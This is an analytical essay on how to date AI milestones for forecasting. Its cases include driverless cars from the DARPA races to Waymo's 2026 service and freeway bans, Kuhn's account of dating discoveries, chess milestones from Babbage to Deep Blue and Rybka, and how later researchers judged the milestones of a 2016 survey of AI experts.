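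DARPA held its first desert race in 2004, and the best vehicle got just over seven miles. In 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's car won. The 2007 race ran about 60 miles in traffic on the streets of a disused air base, and six of the eleven starters finished. In October 2020 Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened paid driverless rides to the general public in part of the Phoenix area.

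By late 2026 the service had grown to more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 markets, up from about 50,000 rides a week in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays a TechCrunch report. It still fell short of what a human taxi driver can do, so the last row of the table lists that goal as open.

| Event counted as the achievement | Date | Years from the Futurama exhibit (1939) | Years from Dickmanns's van (1987) | Years from DARPA's announcement (2002) |
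|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long motorway drives | 1995 | 56 | 8 | Earlier than the start |
| Desert race | 2005 | 66 | 18 | 3 |
| Urban race | 2007 | 68 | 20 | 5 |
| Paid public rides with no one at the wheel | 2020 | 81 | 33 | 18 |
| Driving wherever and whenever a person can | Open in late 2026 | At least 87 | At least 39 | At least 24 |

If dependable use counts as the achievement, 33 years is the most defensible single figure. The Futurama cars had drivers, and DARPA's announcement was about a desert race, so it is a poor description of the goal that a taxi service meets.

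The 1995 drives were on motorways, the part of the task that took longest to reach the public. Waymo started driverless rides on California's freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. It stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and resumed them in July. On November 11 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways again, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) reports that Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas.

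Unlike a first demonstration, a service can stop after it has been recorded as an achievement. An analyst who recorded freeway driving as achieved in November 2025 would have had to decide six months later whether to erase the entry. One remedy is to require a full year of unbroken service. Freeway driving would not qualify, because its two periods of service lasted about six months and four months. City driving in Phoenix would, because it started in 2020 and was still going in 2026.

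### Is a car driverless if people help it?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and has marked them every New Year since. He predicted that before 2032 no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, keeps his comment from a year earlier that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He doesn't count the prediction as wrong, because people help the cars.

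Brooks describes several ways people help driverless cars. When a car is unsure, it can send camera images to a remote worker, who tells it what to do. Customer agents answer riders' complaints, and gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as shutting a door a passenger left open. Remote workers don't steer, but Brooks argues that the industry promised cars that needed no such help. He says the cars are believed to ask for help every few miles, but gives no evidence for this.

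His complaint about promises is well founded. He keeps a chart of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true.

Brooks later loosened his definition for a different prediction, that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the summer of 2026, he accepts services with remote helpers, but not those with a safety driver in a front seat. The change did not put that prediction at risk, since Waymo was aiming for about ten cities that year. His 2032 date, however, holds only under the stricter definition.

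Whether remote help matters depends on how the analyst words the milestone. Passengers rely on the car to get them to the right place safely, and may never learn that someone in an office helped it. Waymo has achieved the milestone if it is worded as a taxi ride with nobody at the wheel, but if the car must need no human help, the milestone is censored, meaning not yet achieved. A forecaster interested in taxi drivers' jobs can use the looser wording, though some of the work has moved to remote staff.

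### Why one good drive doesn't make a service

Any single drive is mostly ordinary driving. Suppose an awkward situation, such as a police car weaving across a freeway to slow the traffic, comes up once in 100,000 miles. A car would have a 0.06% chance of meeting it in a 60-mile race and about a 3% chance on a drive from Pittsburgh to San Diego. Waymo's fleet adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so it would meet the same situation five or six times a day.

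Finishing a race is weak evidence that a car is dependable. If a car fails at a steady rate, once every *k* miles on average, its chance of covering *d* miles without a failure is e^(−d/k). Six finishers out of eleven in a 60-mile race is roughly what we would expect if such cars failed once every 100 miles. Someone who drove one for 12,000 miles a year would have about 120 failures.

Showing that a car is safe takes far more driving than showing that it can drive itself. El Español reports that human drivers in Waymo's areas have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A car would have to drive about 800,000 miles, or about 280 trips from Pittsburgh to San Diego, without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than those drivers.

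Making a system reliable can also take many years, even when its failure rate halves at regular intervals. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, looks at how far Tesla's driver-assistance software drives before a person takes over. That distance doubled about every 20 months. At that pace, a tenfold improvement takes five and a half years and a thousandfold one nearly 17. The pace is only a rough guide to how long driverless cars in general needed, because the data come from drivers who choose when to switch the software on, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla.

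Rare situations can also affect a whole fleet at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from staff. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, so waiting cars blocked junctions. A test at a single dark junction would not have revealed this problem.

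A driverless service can be safer than human drivers on average and still handle one kind of situation worse than almost any driver would. By mid-2026, Waymo's own data, summarised by El Español, covered 271.3 million driverless miles and showed 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% below the human rate. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the newspaper's analysis of federal data also found the crash rate falling. But California barred Waymo from freeways because of particular failures. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes three cars entering one closed construction zone and another trying to pass police who were slowing traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction-zone cases.

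Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the slow arrival of driverless cars to a feedback loop limited by safety. Better cars could drive in more realistic conditions, which gave developers better data, which led to better cars. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and other games, went through a similar loop in hours because a lost game harms no one. For cars it took over two decades, since each round could only be a little larger than the last without endangering people. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* likewise attributes the pace to field trials for each new version. On this account, developers were still building the ability in the years between demonstration and service, rather than being slow to sell a finished one.

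Later goals are less certain to need such a loop. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that AI systems will often have to learn unusual cases while doing real tasks inside real organisations. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, asks whether more capable systems might instead carry over what they learn in areas where data are easy to collect. If they can, the gap between demonstration and use should shrink, and driverless cars will be a poor guide to it.

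### How long older technologies waited

Economists were measuring the time between invention and use long before AI forecasters became interested in it. In a 1962 study, John Enos dated eleven petroleum refining processes and compared them with 35 inventions from other industries. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a third case, the economic historian Paul David's work on electricity in factories.

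| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enos, refining processes | Invention | First commercial use | About 11 on average |
| Enos, other industries | Invention | First commercial use | About 14 on average |
| Comin and Hobijn | Invention, anywhere | A given country adopts the technology | About 45 on average |
| David, electricity | Edison's first central power station | Gains appear in productivity figures | Nearly 40 |
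| Driverless cars | 2007 urban race | First paid public rides | 13 |

The lag for driverless cars looks typical beside Enos's figures only if the race counts as the invention. Counting from the 1995 motorway drives makes it 25 years. The much longer lag in Comin and Hobijn's study mostly reflects how late many countries took up technologies that others already used, so it is weak evidence of how hard the technologies were to make work. Comin and Hobijn also estimated the adoption dates from the shape of each technology's later growth, because there are few records of first use.

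All these lags start from a working invention, so they estimate the time from first demonstration to dependable use. A forecaster can't use them as the time needed to reach a goal that nobody has demonstrated. The lags also leave out inventions that never found a use, much as a list of solved conjectures leaves out the open ones.

Researchers disagree about whether the old lags still apply. Comin and Hobijn found that newer technologies spread faster, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI is speeding up adoption further. One survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But generative AI accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and computers cost much more. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that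 this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. If that is right, average lags for oil refineries and telephones have little bearing on AI.

### What else use has to wait for

A driverless taxi service depends on more than the cars' ability to drive. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) quotes Kara Kockelman, a civil engineer at the University of Texas, who attributes the choice of Texas largely to its permissive rules. The state has allowed driverless vehicles since 2017. Price and demand matter too. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports more than 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September, but nearly half the miles had no passenger. Empty miles don't mean the cars drive worse, so an analyst who waited for a profitable service would partly be dating changes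 in the taxi market.

Defenders of the rule can reply that these obstacles often reflect a system's ability. California issued its freeway order because the cars kept entering construction zones. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about Cruise, a rival of Waymo that General Motors owned. Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its licence, and its safety record was worse than Waymo's. Cost also depends partly on ability, since Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether driverless taxis make money.

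That reply doesn't cover every delay. The analyst can check whether an obstacle would disappear if the system worked perfectly. A ban imposed after repeated failures would disappear, but a lack of customers would not. The analyst can also remove much of the legal delay by using the date from the first place that allowed the service, as the table does with Phoenix. Permissive places may accept a worse system, so the analyst should still ask for a safety record comparable with people's.

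A harder problem is that dependable use has no natural threshold. Paid rides began in one Phoenix suburb and their number rose for years, with no clear point at which the goal was met. "Ordinary conditions" also vary from place to place. In San Antonio they include floods, one of which washed a Waymo car off a road in 2026, and in Minneapolis they include months of snow. Waymo's northernmost service area was Denver, which is south of Minneapolis.

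Such judgements can go out of date quickly. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla was not on a path to a real driverless service. By December, Texas Public Radio was reporting driverless Tesla rides in Texas and Florida, and the number of autonomous vehicles Tesla had registered in Texas had risen from 42 in May to more than 1,500 in November. Registrations don't show how many cars were carrying passengers, but Tesla now appeared to have a service.

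In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor, the rule's best-known defenders, argue that no level of ability brings sudden effects, so a company's announcement that it has built AGI would not give anyone a reason to act. They also expect a goal defined by economically valuable work to keep changing, because automation lowers the value of the tasks it takes over and people turn to others. An analyst who accepts this could still date the arrival of a particular service, such as driverless taxis in Phoenix, but would never record an achievement date for AGI.

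An analyst can make the date less ambiguous by fixing a threshold in advance, such as a number of paying customers, a list of conditions and a minimum period of service. The number will be arbitrary, but fast growth makes it matter less. Waymo's weekly rides rose about tenfold in roughly two years after May 2024, so thresholds at the two ends of that range would give dates only about two years apart. Whether the threshold requires service in one suburb or in fifty cities makes a far bigger difference, and that choice depends on what the forecaster wants to know.

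Some goals have no users. People set the goal of winning a draughts title to see whether a machine could do it, so the dependable-use rule would leave Chinook's title permanently censored. Mathematical goals do have users of a kind, because mathematicians build on a theorem once they trust its proof. The Clay Institute's two-year wait before it will consider a prize is close to a dependable-use rule for proofs.

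## Recording several dates instead of one, with chess as the example

An analyst who cannot decide between these rules can record a date under each one and let users of the record choose. Caution is one reason to do this. Another is that a single date may be a mistake in principle, as the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argued about scientific discoveries in "The Historical Structure of Scientific Discovery" (*Science*, June 1962).

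### When did chemists discover oxygen?

*Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), reworks the article and tells the story of oxygen. In 1774 the English clergyman Joseph Priestley heated red oxide of mercury, collected the gas it gave off, and took it for nitrous oxide, which he already knew. In 1775 he decided it was common air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, a substance chemists then believed burning things gave off. Antoine Lavoisier began similar work in France, possibly after a hint from Priestley, and reported early in 1775 that the gas was ordinary air in an unusually pure form. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct gas and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, which Priestley never accepted.

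Kuhn found something wrong with every candidate date. Priestley's sample was impure, and if holding impure oxygen counts as discovering it, then everyone who had bottled air had discovered it too. In 1775 neither Priestley nor Lavoisier knew what the gas was. Lavoisier's work of 1777 has the best claim to be the discovery, but he went on believing that oxygen gas was a "principle of acidity" combined with caloric, the supposed matter of heat. Chemists gave up the principle of acidity only after 1810, and caloric survived until the 1860s. By then oxygen had long been a standard chemical substance, so waiting for an entirely correct theory would date the discovery too late.

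Kuhn concluded that discovering a new sort of thing involves recognising "both that something is and what it is", and that learning what it is takes time. He dated the discovery of oxygen only to between 1774 and 1777 or shortly afterwards, and considered any exact date within those limits arbitrary. He set narrower limits for the emergence of X-rays, between November 8 and December 28, 1895, the seven weeks in which Wilhelm Röntgen worked out why a screen in his laboratory had glowed.

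### Does the argument carry over to goals?

Kuhn allowed an exception for scientists who already have the right concepts, who can find a thing and know what it is in the same instant. Schindler, in *Kuhn on Scientific Discovery*, points out that the *Science* article drew this distinction more clearly than the book did. Kuhn wrote in the article that nothing tells the scientist or the historian when an unexpected discovery is complete. For discoveries that people expected, such as the missing elements in the periodic table, only a lack of records can keep a historian from naming the time and place.

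AI goals count as expected discoveries, because somebody stated each goal before anyone reached it. On Kuhn's account, a well-stated goal should therefore have an exact achievement date.

Even an expected discovery can take time to confirm. Schindler (2015), in *Scientific Discovery*, gives the example of the Higgs boson, a particle whose existence follows from work that Peter Higgs and others published in 1964. Physicists took the prediction seriously only after 1971, when Gerard 't Hooft showed that the theory containing it was mathematically workable. Experiments at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, found a particle like it in July 2012 and confirmed its essential properties in March 2013. The wait was between 41 and 49 years, depending on the dates chosen, and most of that difference comes from the choice of start date.

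Kuhn's exception also requires people to have understood the goal when they set it. For a loose goal such as common sense or AGI, researchers often work out what they meant only when a machine comes close, as they did with the Winograd Schema Challenge. Dating such a goal is much like dating the discovery of oxygen, and Kuhn's account has the same gap in both cases because he never explained how correct an understanding has to be.

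Schindler illustrates the gap with the electron. Physicists credit J. J. Thomson with discovering it in 1897, but Johann Hittorf had observed cathode rays, which consist of electrons, in 1869. Nobody knew until about 1927 that electrons also behave like waves. The discovery dates to 1869 if it requires no understanding of what was observed, and to 1927 at the earliest if it requires full understanding. Someone dating AGI similarly has to decide how much of human ability is enough.

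Kuhn's argument is therefore strong for loosely stated goals and for abilities that appear in a system without anyone having aimed at them, but weak for goals with an exact test. If those goals also need several dates, there must be another reason. Chess is a good place to look for one because its records are unusually complete and hardly anyone disputes who beat whom.

### When did champion-level chess become a goal?

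The milestone in this example is always playing chess as well as the best person in the world. The earliest candidate for the date it was posed is 1864, when the English computing pioneer Charles Babbage published his memoir, *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher*. He argued that an automaton could play any game of skill, and that the mechanical computer he had designed had more than enough capacity for chess. But he didn't set out to beat the best players.

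Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, presented a paper on programming a computer to play chess in 1949 and published it in 1950. He aimed for a skilful game, perhaps comparable to a good human player's, and set aside perfect play as impractical and merely legal play as trivial. This goal is much closer to the milestone than Babbage's claim, but a good player is far weaker than a champion.

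The date of the first serious attempt at chess depends on how much of the game a machine must play. Around 1912 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built an automaton that could play only one endgame, winning with a king and rook against a lone king. *Computers and Chess*, an online history, describes a later program for the MANIAC I computer that played without bishops. It took 12 minutes to search four moves deep, and with bishops the search would have taken three hours. Alex Bernstein's program of 1957 played the whole game on an IBM 704, which ran 42,000 instructions a second. It took eight minutes to look four moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. Since the task is to play the whole game, 1957 is the best date.

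In the same year, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. His is the earliest of these statements to name the champion's level. It is not quite the milestone either, because a machine can beat the champion without holding the title, but most readers would treat the two as one goal.

The first agreed test came in 1980, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin set up a $100,000 prize for the first program to beat a reigning world champion (Peterson 1997, *Silicon Champions of the Game*). Success did not yet look near when he set the test. In 1984, a panel of experts at a computing conference could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player (Computer History Museum, *Endgame*).

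### When did a machine reach it?

Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. The year before, it had won one game against him but lost the match. By the end of July 1997, its makers had received Fredkin's $100,000 prize, which Feng Hsu, Murray Campbell and A. Joseph Hoane Jr. were to split, according to the Los Angeles Times article *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*. Under the first-demonstration rule, the achievement date is 1997.

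AI Impacts doesn't use that date, arguing that the match did not show Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. A simple calculation supports this. Half of the six games were draws, and if two equal players draw half their games, each has about a 39% chance of winning a six-game match outright. Winning one match by a single point is therefore weak evidence that Deep Blue was stronger.

The group relied on ratings instead. The Elo system turns the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score. A player who is *D* points ahead should average 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) points a game, where a win is worth one point and a draw half. AI Impacts took its machine ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which tests programs and publishes a list. In 2006 the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on that list, 51 points above Kasparov's human record of 2851. That lead gives an expected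 score of 57%.

Rybka's rating was also above the 2882 that Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014, so using the later human record wouldn't change the year. AI Impacts adds that this record is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, because top players learn from them. An analyst can keep AI's influence out of the human standard by using the record from before the crossing.

Comparing engine ratings with human ratings is harder. Elo predictions depend only on the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 100 points to every engine on the Swedish list would leave its predictions for games between engines unchanged, but engine ratings would pass human ones at an earlier date. Only games between engines and rated people can link the two scales, and AI Impacts doesn't explain how the Swedish association linked them.

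The possible error is still modest. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a forum post that also uses the Swedish list, starts in 1984 with a home chess machine rated 1631. Between that machine and Rybka, the top rating rose about 58 points a year. If the scales were misaligned by 100 points, the crossing would move less than two years. The post dates the crossing to 2005, with the program Shredder 9. It compares engines with Kasparov's and Carlsen's ratings over time instead of with the all-time record, which may account for the difference.

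A more serious problem is that Deep Blue was never on the list. The Swedish association tested programs on ordinary computers, such as the 1200 MHz desktop processor that ran Shredder 9, whereas IBM built Deep Blue specially for chess. Such machines had long been far ahead of ordinary computers. In September 1983 Belle, a chess machine from Bell Labs, had a US rating of 2203, some 570 points above the home machine at the start of the Swedish list. The two ratings come from different scales, so the gap is rough, but at 58 points a year it is about ten years of progress, close to the nine years between Deep Blue's win and Rybka's rating.

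So 2006 is a good date for when a program on a home computer overtook the best human players, though a machine of some other kind may have done so earlier. Match results are consistent with this date. In 2002 and 2003 leading players drew three matches against programs running on commercially available computers, and late in 2006 a program of that kind beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik.

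AI Impacts was less strict about Go. It dates superhuman play to 2017, based partly on a three-game match that May in which AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. AI Impacts accepts that the match did not prove AlphaGo was better overall. But in October DeepMind revealed a new version that beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. AI Impacts argues that if the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the new one should win more than half.

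The 11% figure comes from the Elo model, in which odds multiply. The new version's odds against the old one were 89 to 11, so it breaks even with Ke Jie if the old version's odds against him were 11 to 89. This assumes that a program that beats its predecessor improves equally against people, which may not be true of a program trained by playing against itself. There is no similar argument for Deep Blue because IBM retired it after the match.

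The best date for chess under the dependable-use rule is also about 2006. Nobody outside IBM could rely on Deep Blue, but anyone could run a program like Rybka at home, and players used such programs to prepare and to check their games.

### The full grid

The table pairs each posing date with each achievement date.

| Posing event | Rule | Year | Years to Deep Blue's match win (1997) | Years to the top engine rating (2006) |
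|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage's memoir | First statement, if playing chess is enough | 1864 | 133 | 142 |
| Shannon's paper | First statement, if playing well is enough | 1950 | 47 | 56 |
| Simon's prediction | First statement that names the champion's level | 1957 | 40 | 49 |
| Bernstein's program | First serious attempt | 1957 | 40 | 49 |
| Fredkin Prize | First agreed test | 1980 | 17 | 26 |

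The durations run from 17 years to 142. The choice of start date changes the duration by up to 116 years, while the choice of end date changes it by nine. The start date still matters more if Babbage is excluded, since Shannon's paper and the Fredkin Prize are 30 years apart. For a base rate, the long-debated question of whether Deep Blue was really better than Kasparov therefore matters much less than the less-discussed question of when anyone set the goal.

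The extreme figure of 142 years runs from when one person set a goal to when another person's goal was achieved. Neither Babbage nor Shannon set the goal that Deep Blue reached. Babbage claimed that a machine could play chess, and Bernstein's program showed this in 1957, 93 years after his claim. Shannon wanted something like a good human player. Belle had a master's rating by 1983 and surely met that standard, so his goal took at most 33 years.

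If the goal is held fixed, only the rows for 1957 and 1980 remain, and the durations run from 17 to 49 years. A forecaster should use 40 years for the time until a machine first beat the champion, and 49 years for the time until anybody could own such a machine. The 17-year figure is correct for the prize, but Simon had stated the same goal 23 years before Fredkin offered the prize.

### The prize's lower tiers

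Fredkin's scheme had two smaller prizes as well as the main one, and programs won both of them first.

| Prize | Condition | Winner | Year met | Years from 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | A US master's rating, 2200 | Belle | 1983 | 3 |
| $10,000 | A performance above 2500 over 25 games in a row | Deep Thought | 1988 | 8 |
| $100,000 | Beat the world champion | Deep Blue | 1997 | 17 |

None of this makes the 1997 date wrong or uncertain. A historian who writes that machines conquered chess in 1983 is using a different goal, master-level play, and 1983 is the right date for that goal. Creative Computing (1984) reported that professionals saw Belle as far weaker than the former champion Bobby Fischer, but that the man in the street could not have told them apart.

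The middle prize shows how easily wording can change a goal. Students at Carnegie Mellon University built its winner, Deep Thought. *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize* (Berliner, 1989) reports that the program astounded everyone by beating Igor Ivanov, a player generally thought as strong as an average grandmaster, although bugs had spoiled its results at the US Open. The prize condition concerned a run of 25 games, but Time described the award as being for "a grand-master rating", which a player has to maintain. A reader could easily take that to mean the grandmaster title, which has its own requirements, so an analyst working from the magazine might record a milestone that nobody had set.

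The speed of play also matters. *Creative Computing* notes that by 1984 the best programs had beaten grandmasters several times at blitz, in which players move so fast that they often overlook tactics. Chess 4.7, for example, had beaten the West German player Robert Hübner at blitz. According to the museum, two wins over grandmasters in 1989, by the Carnegie Mellon machines Deep Thought and Hitech, helped bring the world title within reach. The date when a computer first beat a grandmaster is therefore in the 1980s or earlier, depending on how fast the game was played.

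Some goals also came with a deadline. In 1968 David Levy, an international master (the title below grandmaster), bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978. An analyst should record that the goal of beating Levy by 1978 was not met. Beating him at any time is a separate goal, which Deep Thought achieved in a 1989 match.

These tiers are a good reason to give chess several entries in a record, with separate dates for beginner, master and champion level. The three dates mark different milestones, so using 1988 as a compromise would be a mistake.

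### Writing uncertain dates as bounds

Sometimes the analyst has chosen a rule and a goal but doesn't know the date. AI Impacts' page on Go records this uncertainty clearly. It gives the beginner date as "<1987" and carries the uncertainty through the arithmetic, so the stage from the first program in 1968 to beginner level is "0-19 years" and the stage from beginner to superhuman level is ">30 years".

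The bounds on the two stages are linked because the stages always total 49 years. If programs reached beginner level in 1970, the first stage lasted 2 years and the second 47. If they reached it in 1986, the stages lasted 18 and 31 years. The missing date therefore greatly affects estimates of how long machines take to cross the human range, but not the length of the whole wait. Recording a single guess such as 1980 would hide this.

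The notation is useful only if people keep it, and summaries tend to drop it. The one-line summaries in AI Impacts (2020) keep the bound for Go, "over 30 years", but give chess as "around 50 years". The chess figure should also be a minimum, because AI Impacts concluded that machines had entered the human range of ability by 1957 "at the latest". An unsourced chart on the same page would put the entry at about 1950 and the duration at 56 years.

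The summary on the same page gives about 11 years for the progress of chess programs beyond the human level, but the text further down gives at least 14. The longer period runs from 2006 to 2020, when the best program had a rating of 3558. The shorter one probably ends in 2017, when AlphaZero appeared, but a reader has to guess because the summary doesn't include the dates.

Bounds are useful when a fact is unknown, but not when people disagree about which rule to use. The right tournament records could narrow "<1987" to a single year. More records couldn't narrow the 17 to 142 years for chess, because every figure in the grid is already exact. Writing the chess duration as "17–142 years" would suggest one true value, and a reader might take the midpoint, about 80 years, which matches no pair of events. It is better to print the grid and use bounds only in cells where facts are missing.

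### What several dates cost

A grid is more truthful than a single figure, but a forecaster eventually needs one number for each goal. Averaging the cells is a poor way to get it, because the mean depends on how many candidate dates someone thought to list. The mean of the ten durations for chess is 60 years. Merging the two 1957 rows, which have the same dates, raises it to 64, and dropping Babbage from the original ten lowers it to 40.5. Adding a row for Torres Quevedo's automaton would change it again.

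The grid also gives a biased analyst more dates to choose from. Someone who wanted AI to look fast could report that chess took 17 years, and someone who wanted it to look slow could report 56, counting from Shannon to Rybka. Either could cite a respectable source for both dates. Thirty milestones with just two defensible durations each allow more than a billion different data sets. Even an honest analyst who settles each case on its merits can easily drift towards the answer he expects if he has already seen the durations.

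An analyst can record several dates and keep the main advantage of recording one, which is that critics can check every entry against a published rule. That advantage comes from fixing the rule in advance. The analyst can choose one pair of rules before collecting any data, such as starting the clock at the first statement and stopping it at the first demonstration. They can then calculate the main result from that pair alone and publish the other dates beside it. Readers who prefer another pair can redo the calculation and see whether the author's choice was unusual.

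A single rule also hides inconsistencies that a grid reveals. AI Impacts dated superhuman chess from a rating list but superhuman Go from a match, supported by a calculation. If it had used a match for both, AI would have taken 40 years to cross the human range in chess instead of 49.

Recording several dates also takes work, and it is less useful for most goals than for chess. The dates are useful only if they are comparable across goals, and many goals would have blanks, especially for the first agreed test and for dependable use. People write tests for the goals that are easy to specify, so the blanks are not random. If an analyst averages each column separately, the column for agreed tests will cover a different and probably easier set of goals than the column for first statements. Part of the difference between the averages will then come from the goals rather than the dating rule, and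 the analyst can separate the two effects only by using milestones with dates in both columns.

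## How surveys and panels ruled on the same milestones

Critics can use a published rule to check a date only if two people who apply it to the same milestone get the same answer. One survey of AI researchers lets us test for such agreement, because three groups have since judged which of its milestones machines had met.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) drew up the list of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In May and June 2016 they asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach each milestone. Of the 1,634 people they contacted, 352 answered, and each milestone was considered by at least 24 of them. Three later surveys reused all or part of the list.

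| Survey | Respondents | Milestones | What respondents had to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 32 | When each would be feasible |
| 2019 | 296 | 18 of the 32, plus 4 new ones | When each would be achieved and made public |
| 2022 | About 740 | The same 32 | When each would be feasible |
| 2023 | 2,778 | The same 32, plus 7 new ones | When each would be feasible |

The lists match less closely than they appear to in the table. The 2022 and 2023 surveys made only minor edits to the 2016 descriptions, but the 2019 team reworded some. For example, the 2016 respondents estimated when AI could write an essay for a high-school history class, while the 2019 description specified a ten-page essay for a college class.

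### Feasible, or achieved and made public

The 2016 survey counted a milestone as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could reach it in less than a year if it chose to. It asked respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to. This definition suits forecasters who want to know what AI can do rather than what companies find worth building. But nobody can observe feasibility directly, so forecasts of it are hard to score.

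Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues changed the wording for this reason in the 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", which an outsider can check against the news. Dates under the new wording must be the same or later, because a lab can achieve a milestone only once it is feasible and can announce it only after achieving it.

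The delay between the two dates can be long when nobody is trying. One milestone was to outperform the best human players of Angry Birds, a video game in which players knock down towers with a catapult. Respondents in 2016 thought it would probably be feasible by the middle of 2020, but nobody had done it by 2022. Zhang's team suggest that a large lab might have managed it but that none had tried, since academic groups with less computing power had won most of the yearly contests. The contest's organisers suspected that the usual methods didn't suit the game. The milestone was plainly open under the 2019 wording, but judging it under the 2016 wording means guessing whether Zhang's team or the organisers are right.

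Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, partly got around this when scoring the 2016 forecasts. He reasoned that a lab might need up to a year to do something feasible, so a milestone that was feasible in early 2022 might not be publicly achieved until February 2023. He therefore compared forecasts for the first five and a half years after the survey with public successes up to February 2023. Some milestones could have been feasible without a public success, so he thought his count was probably conservative. When a reader pressed him, he guessed that there was a 40–50% chance that top labs could have reached two of four neglected milestones, including Angry Birds and laundry, if they had spent the previous year on them. He put little weight on this guess.

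The year's allowance makes the 2016 respondents look too cautious, rather than well calibrated, about the milestones that AI reached. In his 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander directly compared the year in which each milestone was met with the year in which the respondents gave it even odds of being feasible. By his dates, 11 milestones had been met, six of them earlier than forecast, two on time and three late. If each success had taken a full year's work, the milestones were feasible a year before his dates, so nine were early, two on time and none late.

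### Three rulings compared

Zhang and colleagues counted two of the 2016 milestones as met by January 1, 2022. Levermore counted 10 of the 32 by February 2023, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15 to allow for judgements he was unsure of. Alexander gave years for 11. The table lists the milestones that best show how the raters decided. "Not counted" means that Zhang's team left a milestone off their list of successes but did not rule that machines had fallen short.

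| Milestone | Zhang and colleagues | Levermore | Alexander | What the ruling depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker at World Series level | Met, July 2019 | Met | Met, 2019 | No dispute |
| Beat professionals at all Atari games | Met, March 2020 | Not met | Not met | Which games and which people count |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | Not met | Met, later changed to not met | Not met | Whether "best" means professionals or the champion |
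| Explain the moves in a computer game | Not counted | Not met, later changed to met | Met, 2022 | How much evidence is enough |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks | Not counted | Not met | Met, 2023 | Cut-off date |
| Write Python code for a sorting method | Not counted | Met | Met, 2021 | Whether training on similar code is allowed |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | Not counted | Met | Met, 2022, in one table but not in another | Which people count, and how noisy the recording is |
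| Beat the best Angry Birds players | Not met | Not met | Not met | No dispute |

Most of the difference between two milestones and ten comes from the extra year, since Alexander dates six of Levermore's ten to 2022. He dates three others to 2021, within the period Zhang's team covered: writing the Python code, sorting images of unfamiliar objects into groups, and building a 3D model of a scene from video. Zhang's team accepted that recent language models might already meet some of the language milestones, but knew of nobody who had tested them against the survey's descriptions. Their count is therefore closer to a list of announced results, while Levermore and Alexander were willing to judge from what they knew of the systems.

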